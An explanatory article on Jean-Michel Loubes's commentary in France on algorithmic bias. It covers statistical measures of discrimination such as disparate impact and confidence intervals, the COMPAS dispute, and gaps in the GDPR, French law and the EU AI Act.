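# Jean-Michel Loubes's public commentary in France on AI bias and European regulation

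## Who Loubes is, what he has said in public, and the laws he comments on

Jean-Michel Loubes is a French statistician in Toulouse who studies bias in machine learning, where an algorithm trained on data treats groups of people differently. Since 2018 he has also addressed French readers, regulators and companies on what the law should require of such algorithms. Most of this commentary is joint work. Its central text is *L’IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique ?* (2018) ("Can everyday AI be ethical?"), which he wrote with the statisticians Philippe Besse and Aurélien Garivier and the law professor Céline Castets-Renard. They treated discrimination as something to measure statistically. They found that European and French law imposed weak duties to explain an algorithm's decisions and no duty to publish its error rate, and they proposed outside audits as one remedy.

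### Career and posts

Loubes received his doctorate in applied mathematics in Toulouse in 2001, held research posts at Paris-Sud and Montpellier, and became a professor in Toulouse in 2007, according to his biography on the website of BCAM, a mathematics research centre in Bilbao. He taught a course on AI bias at BCAM in 2025. He is now on leave from his professorship and works as a research director at Inria, the French national institute for computer science.

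Much of his work uses optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement of mass. This can be used to measure fairness. If a bank's algorithm scores men and women, each group's scores form a distribution, and the least movement needed to turn one into the other measures how far apart the algorithm has placed the groups. The same calculation shows how to bring them closer together.

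From 2019 this work was based at ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, where Loubes held the chair in fair and robust learning. According to AFIA (2021), the French association for artificial intelligence, an international jury picked ANITI in April 2019 as one of four French AI institutes. The chair's stated aim, on ANITI's website, was to build algorithms that predict well without reproducing bias, with mathematical guarantees strong enough to certify their behaviour.

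His more recent positions are closer to regulation. On his own page, Loubes (2025) says that he holds a newer ANITI chair on trustworthy AI, is scientific lead of Regalia (an Inria project on auditing algorithms), and has taken part since 2024 in the AI standards work of AFNOR, the French standards body, and its European counterparts CEN and CENELEC. By July 2026 he was also presenting himself as scientific director of the national institute for AI evaluation, in slides that the ACPR, France's banking and insurance supervisor, published in *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (2026). He therefore has a stake in what he says about audits and standards, since his own teams carry out audits and he helps to write the standards.

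### The public record

The earliest item, *Le phénomène Big Data et les mathématiques* (2016), is a chapter for general readers that Loubes wrote alone. He described the volume, variety and speed of modern data and named the kinds of mathematician needed to handle each. He did not mention discrimination or law, but one remark anticipated his later commentary. He said that a recommendation system that offers people only what it predicts they will like soon traps itself, because it never gets data on whether they would have liked the rest.

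The move into public policy began with Loubes's future co-authors. In 2017 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, opened a national debate on the ethics of algorithms, which led to a report. Besse, Castets-Renard and Garivier submitted a contribution on the fairness of algorithmic decisions. Loubes did not co-write it, but he joined them for the 2018 article, which extends the contribution's fourth section.

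Meanwhile, in March 2018, a government commission led by the mathematician Cédric Villani had published a second report, with proposals for French AI policy and a long part on ethics. The commission wanted to "open the black boxes" of AI and to introduce a discrimination impact assessment, modelled on the one companies already had to make for data protection. Among other questions, the four authors asked how to carry out such an assessment. They remarked that the commission had overlooked decades of American work on the subject.

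In the preprint of October 2018, they wrote that French law took only an individual view of discrimination. In the version published that December in *Statistique et Société*, a journal of the French statistical society, they quoted a 2008 statute on indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Their narrower complaint was that French law recognized indirect discrimination but gave no way of measuring it.

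Two slide decks accompany the article. *Éthique & IA au quotidien* (2018) lists all four authors, and *Impacts & Risques des Algorithmes d’IA* (2020), prepared for a talk at the CNIL, lists Besse, Castets-Renard and Loubes. Only Besse's name appears in the footer of both, so they are better evidence of a shared position than of anything Loubes said aloud. Garivier also presented the joint work alone, in a Paris-Dauphine webinar in December 2020, and credited the other three on the title page (Garivier 2020).

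Loubes has less of a public record in his own name. ANITI links to a profile of him in *Exploreur*, a Toulouse university magazine, whose title says in effect that algorithms could make society fairer. Editors usually write titles, so this one is not enough to attribute that view to him. On 10 May 2023 he gave a talk at the Toulouse School of Economics called *Can we regulate bias and disloyalty of algorithmic decisions?* The announcement has no abstract, so it doesn't show how he answered the question. "Disloyalty" is a literal translation from French. The 2018 paper calls fairness *loyauté* and defines a fair decision as one that does not rest, openly or implicitly, on membership of a protected group.

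The two latest talks come with full slides. In *Audit de biais algorithmiques* (2025), part of a series on AI and finance at the engineering school Télécom Paris, Loubes, Benoit Rottembourg and Rémy Sourial described an audit of algorithms used to recover unpaid telephone bills. At the ACPR meeting on 1 July 2026, Loubes spoke to banks and insurers about how to evaluate bias in AI.

### How an algorithm learns a rule from past cases

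All this concerns algorithms that nobody programs with an explicit rule. Take a credit score. The bank starts from a file of old loans. For each borrower it has a list of characteristics (income, say, or the number of late payments) and a known result: the borrower repaid or defaulted. Training consists in choosing, from some family of formulas, the function *f* that best recovers the results from the characteristics:

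Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₚ) + ε

Here Y is the result, the Xs are the p characteristics, and ε is the part of Y that the characteristics don't explain. In the simplest case *f* is a weighted sum, and training sets the weights. The bank then enters a new applicant's characteristics to get a predicted risk, called the score, and compares it with a threshold to decide yes or no.

The statistician then measures the rule's average error on a test sample of loans that were not used in training. Training is meant to keep average error low, but this does little to protect small groups. A rule can be badly wrong for three applicants in a hundred and still look accurate overall. Loubes made a similar point in his ACPR slides, where he lists average error among the sources of bias because it favours majority groups.

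Besse and colleagues contrast this with an older use of statistics. From the 1930s, following Ronald Fisher, statisticians fitted models mainly to learn whether something such as a drug, a fertiliser or tobacco had an effect. Their models were often simple enough for a reader to see what each variable contributed. Since the late 1990s, researchers have developed many methods essentially for prediction, including random forests and neural networks. The more parameters such a method has, the more data it needs and the harder it is to explain why an applicant got a given score.

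The past cases often record earlier decisions rather than outcomes, and an algorithm trained on loan officers' decisions will learn to imitate the officers, including their prejudices. The four authors describe a trained model as freezing reality as it appeared in the sample, then reproducing it without end. This seems right for a model that a bank trains once and never updates. A bank that retrains its model every year uses new data, but its own earlier decisions have shaped that data. The problem from the 2016 chapter also applies here. As Loubes pointed out in the ACPR slides, nobody observes the default risk of people whom the bank turned down. The 2018 article describes a feedback loop for those the bank accepts. If the algorithm overestimates a borrower's risk, the bank charges more interest, which raises the repayments and makes default more likely.

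### What the authors left out

The four authors considered only algorithms of this kind, which are used for decisions on credit, insurance, health care, jobs and policing. In both slide decks they excluded "science fiction", giving transhumanism, the technological singularity and Asimov's laws of robotics as examples. They made the same restriction in the article without using the phrase. They also left out systems that learn by trial and error, such as the Go program AlphaGo, and algorithms that continually adjust what online shops display, whose consequences they considered less critical.

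In the 2020 slides they supported this choice by saying that such everyday uses make up 95% of AI applications, a figure they credit to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. That figure is now out of date. Loubes spent much of his July 2026 talk on generative AI, and told the ACPR audience that methods designed for predictive models cannot be applied to it directly, because a text generator has no single correct output to check against and its users do not declare which group they belong to. The 2018 argument is best read as applying to scores and yes-or-no decisions, which banks and employers still make in great numbers.

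The authors left out privacy and competition for a different reason. They thought others had already identified both problems well. The CNIL was concentrating on personal data, with a risk assessment for companies to complete and fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The reason is sound for competition, since price-fixing by algorithm has little to do with whether a score is fair. Privacy is harder to separate from fairness, because an auditor checking whether an algorithm disadvantages an ethnic group generally needs to know who belongs to it, and ethnic origin is among the data that privacy law protects most strictly.

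### The GDPR and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018, seven months before the article appeared. It governs what organisations may do with personal data and gives people certain rights when a significant decision about them is fully automated. France adapted its 1978 data protection law in June 2018. The authors had these texts and French criminal law on discrimination to work with.

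The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, approaches the matter from the side of the system and what people use it for. Its duties rise with the risk:

- It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and the inference of emotions at work.
- It places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including a duty on their providers to detect and reduce bias. One list of these, Annex III, covers uses in areas such as hiring, education, policing and credit. Another, Annex I, covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.
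- It requires openness about chatbots and AI-generated content, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.
- It leaves most other systems largely alone.

A system that assesses whether someone is creditworthy counts as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines, as the ACPR summarised them in July 2026, exclude systems that only set the interest rate from that category. They also make the intended purpose the sole test, so involving a human in the process does not change the classification. Under the GDPR, by contrast, much depends on whether a human took part.

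Logistic regression, a standard method for credit scores and one of the techniques in the 2018 article, may or may not count as AI under the Act. The ACPR called the Commission's guidance on this point ambiguous, and European financial authorities tried and failed to have the text amended.

The timetable has also changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a simplification package that would have delayed the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready. On 7 May 2026 negotiators agreed on fixed dates instead. The ACPR and the CNIL both presented those dates on 1 July, while adoption was still pending. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

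| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on "nudification" systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit and hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

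The delay came from waiting for standards from CEN and CENELEC, in whose work Loubes takes part. The ACPR still listed these standards as awaited in July 2026. A French bank that scores loan applicants therefore has no duty under the AI Act to look for bias in the score until December 2027. Until then, it is bound mainly by the GDPR, French discrimination law and the rules of its own sector, so the legal gaps that the four authors described in 2018 matter for longer than the passage of the AI Act suggests.

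## The case for measuring discrimination statistically

The four authors start from the difficulty of proving discrimination. The French penal code prohibits treating people differently on listed grounds, among them origin, sex, age, surname and place of residence. Refusing someone a job, a good or a service on one of these grounds carries up to three years in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros. But a rejected applicant usually can't find out how the same employer or bank treated anyone else.

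The most effective remedy, and often the only one according to Besse and colleagues, is what the French call *testing*. Campaigners send an employer two CVs that differ only in, say, the applicant's name, and see which one gets an interview. French law had treated this as an unfair way to obtain evidence, but in June 2002 the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, held that judges could not exclude the evidence for that reason. The penal code now explicitly allows testing.

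The authors add that victims must prove an intent to discriminate, which is hard when an algorithm's developers may have had none. This is true of the criminal offence. But the Défenseur des droits, the French public authority that handles discrimination complaints, explains in its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) that claimants in civil and administrative cases need only bring evidence that suggests discrimination. Statistics can serve as such evidence. The four authors left this out, so they somewhat overstated the difficulty. Their other complaint, that the 2008 statute gives no way of measuring indirect discrimination, is still valid.

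### Deleting the sensitive variable

The GDPR's limits on sensitive data push companies towards removing sex or ethnic origin from the data before training. The authors argue that this does not prevent bias, because shopping habits, opinions on social networks and location data can reveal the same information. It also makes the bias harder to detect.

Besse and Loubes had evidence for this from a paper they wrote with two other statisticians a few months earlier, *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018). They used a standard data set of 29,825 people that records whether each earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and trained two kinds of model to predict this, with and without the columns for sex and origin. Logistic regression predicted a high income for women at 0.25 times the rate for men with those columns and 0.27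 times without them. For a random forest, the ratio was 0.32 both times. Occupation, working hours and the other remaining columns evidently carried nearly all the information about sex that the models needed.

### Testing one person at a time

For individual discrimination, the authors adapt the two-CV method to software. Their version switches the sensitive variable for everyone in a test sample, so that women become men and men become women, then runs the algorithm again and lists the people whose decision has changed. They say anyone who would have got the loan as a member of the other sex has suffered discrimination, even if there are too few such people to be statistically significant, and each of them could sue.

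The authors warn that the test needs the sensitive variable. It can also miss disparities between groups. A model that never receives a person's sex can't change its decision when someone switches that variable, so it passes with no changed decisions. The logistic regression trained on the income data without sex and origin would pass, although it predicts high incomes for women at about a quarter of the rate for men.

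### Comparing groups

The group test starts from a two-by-two table. Suppose a bank's algorithm has decided on 1,000 loan applications, with these invented results:

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 360 | 440 | 800 |

The acceptance rates are 35% and 45%. Statisticians can compare them in several ways, for instance by subtracting one from the other. The authors chose the ratio known as disparate impact (DI):

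DI = P(Y=1 | S=0) / P(Y=1 | S=1)

Y=1 means a favourable decision, and S is 0 for people in the protected group and 1 for everyone else. The vertical bar means "given that". Here DI is 0.35/0.45, or 0.78, and a value of 1 would mean equal rates.

The American practice, which the authors trace to California in 1971, is to compare DI with a threshold of 0.8. A lower value counts as a sign of discrimination, though an employer can defend itself by showing that its criteria serve a real business need. The threshold is a rule of thumb with no theory behind it. If it is applied strictly, the bank above fails by 0.02.

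### The uncertainty in the ratio

Another thousand applicants judged by the same algorithm would give a slightly different DI, so Besse, del Barrio and colleagues want a confidence interval. This is a range calculated to contain the true value in a stated share of samples, usually 95%. They complained that researchers often used fairness measures simply as scores, without controlling the risk of a false accusation of discrimination.

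Their method treats DI as a function of four averages: the shares of all applicants who are protected and accepted, unprotected and accepted, protected, and unprotected. In a large sample these averages approximately follow a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. A linear approximation then carries the result over to the ratio. For a two-by-two table, the 95% interval simplifies to

DI ± 1.96 × DI × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂)

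where a and c are the numbers accepted in the protected group and among everyone else, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. For the bank, the square root is about 0.104 and the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.94. With the same acceptance rates and other sample sizes, it changes as follows:

| Applicants | 95% interval for DI | Excludes equality (1)? | Excludes 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 to 1.28 | No | No |
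| 1,000 | 0.62 to 0.94 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 0.73 to 0.83 | Yes | No |
| 100,000 | 0.76 to 0.79 | Yes | Yes |

The first row is rough because the approximation needs large samples. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) mentions resampling as another way to get an interval. This means recomputing the ratio on many random redraws of the data.

With 1,000 applicants, the bank can't claim that the groups have equal chances, but nobody can show that it falls below the American threshold. Even 10,000 applicants wouldn't be enough to settle whether it does. That would take about 51,000, more than many lenders or employers could supply.

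An inconclusive result favours whichever side does not carry the burden of proof, and Besse, del Barrio and colleagues were inconsistent about which side that is. Their formal test assumes that DI is at or below the threshold unless the data show otherwise, so the bank would have to clear itself. But when they found a DI of 0.77 in a well-known dataset of German loans, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87, they concluded that discrimination could not be shown, which gives the bank the benefit of the doubt. Both choices are statistically defensible, and a legislator would have to pick one.

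The intervals also weaken their own finding that training made the inequality in the income data worse. For women, DI fell clearly from 0.36 in the data (0.34 to 0.39) to 0.25 in the logistic regression (0.21 to 0.30). In the random forest it was 0.32, but its interval (0.27 to 0.37) overlaps the one for the data. The intervals also overlap in both comparisons by origin.

### The dispute over COMPAS

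DI counts favourable decisions whether or not they were correct. The four authors mention face recognition systems that failed about 30% of the time on women of African descent and 1% of the time on men of European descent, a disparity visible only in error rates. Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using four quantities for each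 group:

- p is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk.

They obey the equation

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The score correctly flags a fraction p × (1−FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of non-reoffenders, who make up 1−p of the group, gives the false positive rate.

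Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in both groups, but 50% of one group reoffends and 40% of the other. The equation then gives false positive rates of 43% and 29%. Redesigning the score cannot remove that gap while PPV and FNR stay equal across the groups and the reoffending rates differ. In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

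The four authors got Chouldechova's conclusion right but misdescribed Northpointe's defence. They wrote that the company relied on similar overall error rates for the two groups and on similar score distributions, so DI was "not significant". Chouldechova reports the defence as equal positive predictive value, and her charts show clearly different score distributions. In the July paper, Besse, Loubes and their co-authors had also calculated a DI for COMPAS that contradicts the "not significant" claim. It was 0.71, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.74, entirely below 0.8.

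The slip matters because the conclusion does not follow from the conditions in the article. Suppose the score labels half of each group high-risk and misclassifies 35% of each group. If 50% of one group and 40% of the other reoffend, the false positive rates are 35% and 37.5%, so the group that reoffends more has the slightly lower rate. Only equal PPV produces the imbalance that ProPublica found.

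Chouldechova also cautions about p itself, because the data record new arrests and the police never identify many offenders. If they catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the recorded rates are misleading. The four authors wrote that black defendants' reoffending rate was "effectively" higher, but arrest data cannot establish that.

They had a stronger argument when they asked whether anyone should use a score that is wrong 30 to 40% of the time. They cite Dressel and Farid, who found that people recruited online with no legal expertise predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, as did a linear model with two variables. Greater accuracy also reduces the fairness problem. With a PPV of 0.9 in the example above, the false positive rates would be about 7% and 5%. One group's risk of a false label would still be one and a half times the other's, but the score would wrongly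 label far fewer people.

### Repairing the rule or the data

The authors describe two ways to reduce a bias once it has been measured. A developer can penalize the algorithm during training when its predictions depend on the sensitive variable. The developer can also alter the training data until the two groups look alike, so that no algorithm trained on that data can reproduce the difference.

Loubes had worked on the second method with del Barrio, Gordaliza and Fabrice Gamboa, using optimal transport. In the simplest case, with a single characteristic such as income, the repair takes the woman ranked 30th out of 100 women and the man ranked 30th out of 100 men and replaces both their incomes with one value between the two. Each person keeps their rank within their group, and the difference between the groups disappears.

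Both repairs reduce accuracy because they discard information that helped the algorithm match its training sample. How much this matters depends on what the sample records. If it records loan officers' past decisions, a worse match may mean the algorithm copies fewer of their prejudices. If it records actual repayments, the bank can expect to lose money on more loans. The authors ask the statistician to control both error and discrimination, but don't say how to weigh one against the other.

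A repair can also satisfy the group test while failing the individual one. If the bank adjusts new applicants' incomes according to their sex, switching an applicant's sex changes the adjusted income and perhaps the decision. A good DI is also easy to fake. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues point out that one can equalise the rates by changing the results of arbitrarily chosen members of the protected group. The bank in the example could accept 20 of its 130 refused protected applicants at random and report a DI of exactly 1.

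### Too many measures

The statistician Gilbert Saporta raised a more basic difficulty in *Fairness, explainability, paradoxes and bias* (2022), published in the same journal as the 2018 article. He cites one count of more than twenty fairness measures and an IBM toolkit that offers 71. Most of these measures conflict with one another, as in the COMPAS case. Choosing one means choosing a definition of fairness, which he regards as an ethical decision that can't be settled with statistics.

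The bank's table supports his point. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.78, which fails the American rule. But one could just as well compare refusal rates, which are 55% for everyone else and 65% for the protected group, and their ratio of 0.85 would pass.

The four authors had already conceded much of this. They wrote that there were too many definitions and no known legal basis for preferring any of them, and they picked DI because it was widely used. Saporta's objection is therefore a much stronger argument against treating DI as *the* measure of discrimination than against measuring discrimination at all. The purpose of a decision can also narrow the choice of measure. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and university admissions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

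Saporta also argues that unequal rates don't establish discrimination until one has accounted for every other relevant difference between the groups, which may be impossible. Suppose the bank's applicants divide by income like this:

| | Higher income: accepted | Lower income: accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 45 of 75 (60%) | 25 of 125 (20%) |
| Everyone else | 300 of 500 (60%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |

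These add up to the original table, but at each income level the two groups have identical chances. A statistician can't say whether the true DI is 0.78 or 1, because that depends on whether the bank may rely on income. Under French law, a rule that disadvantages a group is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means, so the bank would have to justify its use of income. DI seems most useful earlier, as a reason to demand that justification.

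### The Facebook decision

In 2025 the Défenseur des droits made a finding of roughly this kind. HCAMag reports in *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* that two French women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had complained about Facebook together with the campaign group Global Witness. The campaigners had paid for job adverts and looked at who saw them. The Défenseur des droits does not name the platform in its annual report, but says that women made up 94% of the audience for an early childhood care advert and men 85% of the audience for a pilot advert.

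In Decision 2025-182, the Défenseur treated these results and published studies of algorithms as grounds to presume indirect sex discrimination. HCAMag quotes the finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". The Défenseur recommended that the platform make its job adverts non-discriminatory within three months. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira reports in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that the institute had also accepted Global Witness's research as enough for a presumption.

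A French authority found indirect discrimination by an algorithm using statistical evidence from outsiders who had no access to the code, which answers part of the 2018 complaint. The algorithm also resembles the online-shop systems that the four authors had set aside as less critical, but it is hard to call an algorithm less critical when it decides who hears about a job.

But the Défenseur's decisions are not binding, and only a court could impose a ruling on the parties. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the finding, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). If a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can order it to act by a deadline and then publish a special report naming it.

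The case also did not require a precise measure. If as many men as women could have received the adverts, the DI would be about 0.06 for men with the childcare job advert and 0.18 for women with the pilot advert, both below any plausible threshold. The bank with a DI of 0.78 still has no French rule specifying which ratio to calculate, what value is too low, or which side the doubt counts against when the confidence interval includes the threshold.

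## What the authors found missing in the GDPR and French law

In 2018, an applicant rejected by a bank's algorithm had little chance of learning why, or how often the algorithm was wrong. The four authors complained about both problems and pointed out that the GDPR restricts some of the data needed to test for bias.

### The limits on automated decisions

Since 1978, French law had prohibited decisions with legal effects on a person from being based solely on an automated profile. Besse and colleagues thought that organisations had largely ignored this rule, and noted that no breach had yet led to a penalty.

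Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

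The authors argued that these exceptions remove much of the rule's protection, because credit, housing and most services involve a contract, and people who consent online rarely understand what the algorithm does. The point about consent is convincing, but the one about contracts goes too far, because article 22 requires the automated decision to be *necessary* for the contract. A bank whose staff could review refusals would struggle to show that.

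The GDPR explicitly mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but create no rights by themselves. Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The authors read this as a general description of the system, not tied to any individual case.

### What French law added

Law 2018-493 of June 2018 went further. It bars judges from basing any decision that assesses a person's behaviour on an automated evaluation of their personality. This seems to rule out using a score like COMPAS in a French court.

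A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must, on request, disclose the rules of the processing and the main features of how it applied them, except for legally protected secrets. The authors objected that the exemption for secrets weakened this duty, since a company could easily describe its rules without revealing secrets. But they concluded that only the French administration had a binding duty to explain, which overlooks this duty on companies.

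Public authorities have stricter duties. When they use an algorithm for a decision about an individual, they must say so in the decision. Under the 2018 law, the decision is void if they don't. On request, they must disclose how far the algorithm contributed, what data it used, and which parameters and weights it applied to that person. If the decision was fully automated, they must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm processed the person's case.

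The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French statutes comply with the constitution, upheld these rules on 12 June 2018 but set two limits. An authority can't let an algorithm decide alone if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret, or if the algorithm revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

A public body can't fully automate a decision and also keep the algorithm secret, while a private company could do both. The limit on self-revising algorithms doesn't cover a model that an authority trains once, or retrains and approves before each use, because such a model doesn't revise its own rules. Most of the algorithms in the 2018 article are of this kind.

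Disclosure can also leave out the part that matters. The authors' example is Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions. The government published its code, but each university could keep its deliberations confidential, so applicants still couldn't see how universities had ranked them.

### What an explanation can contain

The authors call a decision *interpretable* if one can trace how the applicant's characteristics led to it, and *explainable* if one can only name the characteristics that counted most. In an invented example, a credit score starts at 50, adds 2 points per thousand euros of monthly income and subtracts 10 for each late payment. An applicant with 2,000 euros a month and one late payment gets 44. If the threshold is 50, the applicant is refused because of the late payment and can check the calculation.

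A random forest combines hundreds of decision trees. A late payment may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, depending on their other characteristics. The authors thought the law barely dealt with such models, and described several partial remedies:

- A statistician can shuffle one variable among the applicants and see how much accuracy drops, which shows how important that variable is overall.
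- A method called LIME fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model only for cases close to the one in question.
- Loubes was working with François Bachoc, Fabrice Gamboa and Laurent Risser on a method that shifts the average of one variable in the test sample, such as income, and tracks how the decisions change.

These methods can expose faults. In one well-known case, researchers found that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, so it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf. To explain a decision to an individual, the authors preferred to identify the change that would have reversed it, such as the income that would have secured the loan.

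They didn't think one rule could suit every use, because a doctor explaining a diagnosis needs something different from a shop choosing an advert. They suggested a graded approach with separate rules for each sector. Society would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a better explanation.

In *European Compliance of AI Systems* (2022), Besse, writing alone, estimated how much accuracy is lost by using a model that can be explained. His example imitated a credit score, using the American income data from the 2018 work and treating a predicted high income as a sign of solvency. A random forest was right 86% of the time and logistic regression 84%. Two points seems a small loss for a decision that a bank can explain, though this is a single, fairly simple dataset.

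Language models add a difficulty that the authors could not have had in mind in 2018. In slides for the ACPR meeting of July 2026, which bear his name and Risser's, Loubes warned that such a model can give a plausible justification for its answer without revealing how it reached it. A bank that had a chatbot write its refusal letters could appear to explain its decisions without giving the real reasons for them.

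### Two court rulings and a new right

The EU Court of Justice has since made the GDPR's rules considerably stronger. The first case concerned a lender that refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. Had it ruled otherwise, the agency would have owed no explanation, and the lender would have owed one without knowing how the score worked.

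This closed a loophole that the four authors had not discussed. It kept the exceptions for contract and consent, and didn't settle how closely a lender must follow a score before article 22 applies.

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), answers the complaint about recital 71 more directly. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that article 15 entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, but it may be sufficient to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, which is close to what the authors had suggested for individual decisions.

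The Court also ruled that a company invoking a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets. The exception for secrets in the French law of 2018 looks hard to defend if companies treat it as automatic.

Both rulings depend on article 22, so they don't apply to a bank whose staff genuinely make the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human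 took part. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Article 86 may take years to have much practical value. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will apply to high-risk systems in use before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private bank that keeps its old scoring model could therefore avoid article 86 indefinitely, and its applicants would have to rely on the GDPR.

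### Publishing the error rate

The authors wrote that neither French law nor the GDPR mentioned the quality of an algorithm's decisions. This was not quite right, because recital 71 of the GDPR asks organisations to use suitable statistical procedures and minimise the risk of error. Besse and colleagues quoted that passage in their 2020 slides for the CNIL and said it was French law that had nothing on the subject. Their narrower claim, that no text required anyone to publish an error rate, is a fair description of the law in 2018.

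They wanted organisations to display this rate, just as French pollsters must publish their margins of uncertainty. They thought people needed the figure to judge whether to act on a decision, such as a medical diagnosis, and that publishing it would make organisations that use algorithms more responsible. Displaying the rate was the only new legal duty they were prepared to ask for, and otherwise they preferred to wait and see how the recent laws worked.

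The comparison with polls has limits, according to the 2020 slides. A poll estimates an average, while a credit or reoffending score predicts what one person will do. Polling 4,000 people instead of 1,000 reduces the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 1.5. But if a reoffending score is wrong 35% of the time, testing it on more people only measures that error rate more precisely.

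A single error rate can also mislead. If 4% of a bank's borrowers default, a rule that accepts all of them is wrong only 4% of the time but is useless. In Besse's credit example, a simple decision tree was wrong for 7.9% of women and 17% of men. But among people with low incomes, it wrongly predicted a high income for 8.1% of the men and 1.6% of the women, so a bank using it would wrongly favour men far more often. To be useful, published figures would have to give false positive and false negative rates for each group.

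The AI Act partly addresses this. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and their providers (usually the developers) must state in the instructions the level of accuracy and how it was measured. Under article 13, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups where appropriate. The Act sets no general minimum for accuracy and leaves providers much freedom in how they measure it.

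Besse was commenting on the April 2021 draft of the AI Act. He thought article 15 filled an important gap, but objected that article 13 provided information to the organisation using the system and not to the person being assessed. The objection still applies to article 13 of the final Act. Elsewhere, the Act does require organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and article 86 adds the right to an explanation, but neither duty includes disclosing the error rate.

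People can still find the figure indirectly. Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in a public EU database and include the instructions, except for systems used in policing, migration and border control. Once these duties apply, a rejected applicant who knows which system the bank used could look up its declared accuracy. The authors, however, wanted the risk of error to accompany the decision itself.

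### Sensitive data for bias tests

The GDPR's strictest rules apply to special categories of data, which cover ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, and genetic and certain biometric data. Sex and age are not included, so a bank needs no special exemption to compare its decisions on men and women. The authors' complaint therefore applies mainly to traits such as ethnic origin and religion.

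Organisations can try to work around the missing data. The 2020 slides cite a 2012 guide for employers by the CNIL and the Défenseur des droits, and mention a method that infers origin from surnames. This method is likely to understate differences between groups. In the earlier example of the bank with 1,000 applicants, the disparate impact was 0.78. Suppose the surname method labels 200 people as protected, 40 of them wrongly, and misses 40 others who are protected. If these errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the measured ratio rises to 0.83, and the bank passes the American threshold of 0.8.

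The original AI Act offered a more direct solution. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias and correct it, and paragraph 5 let them process special categories of data when strictly necessary for this. Besse welcomed this provision in the draft because it ended what he called a form of hypocrisy.

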